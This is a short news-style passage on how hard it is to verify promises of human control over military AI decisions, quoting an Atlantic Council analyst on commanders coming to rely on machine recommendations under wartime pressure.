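The promise to keep humans in control of military decisions is the hardest to check. An officer who approves every machine recommendation in two seconds would leave much the same record as one who had made up their own mind, and no military would willingly show its command software to a rival. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for humans. Without inspecting anything, the governments could settle two questions that TechRadar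 reports they still have to decide: which operations count as major military actions and how much human involvement is enough.
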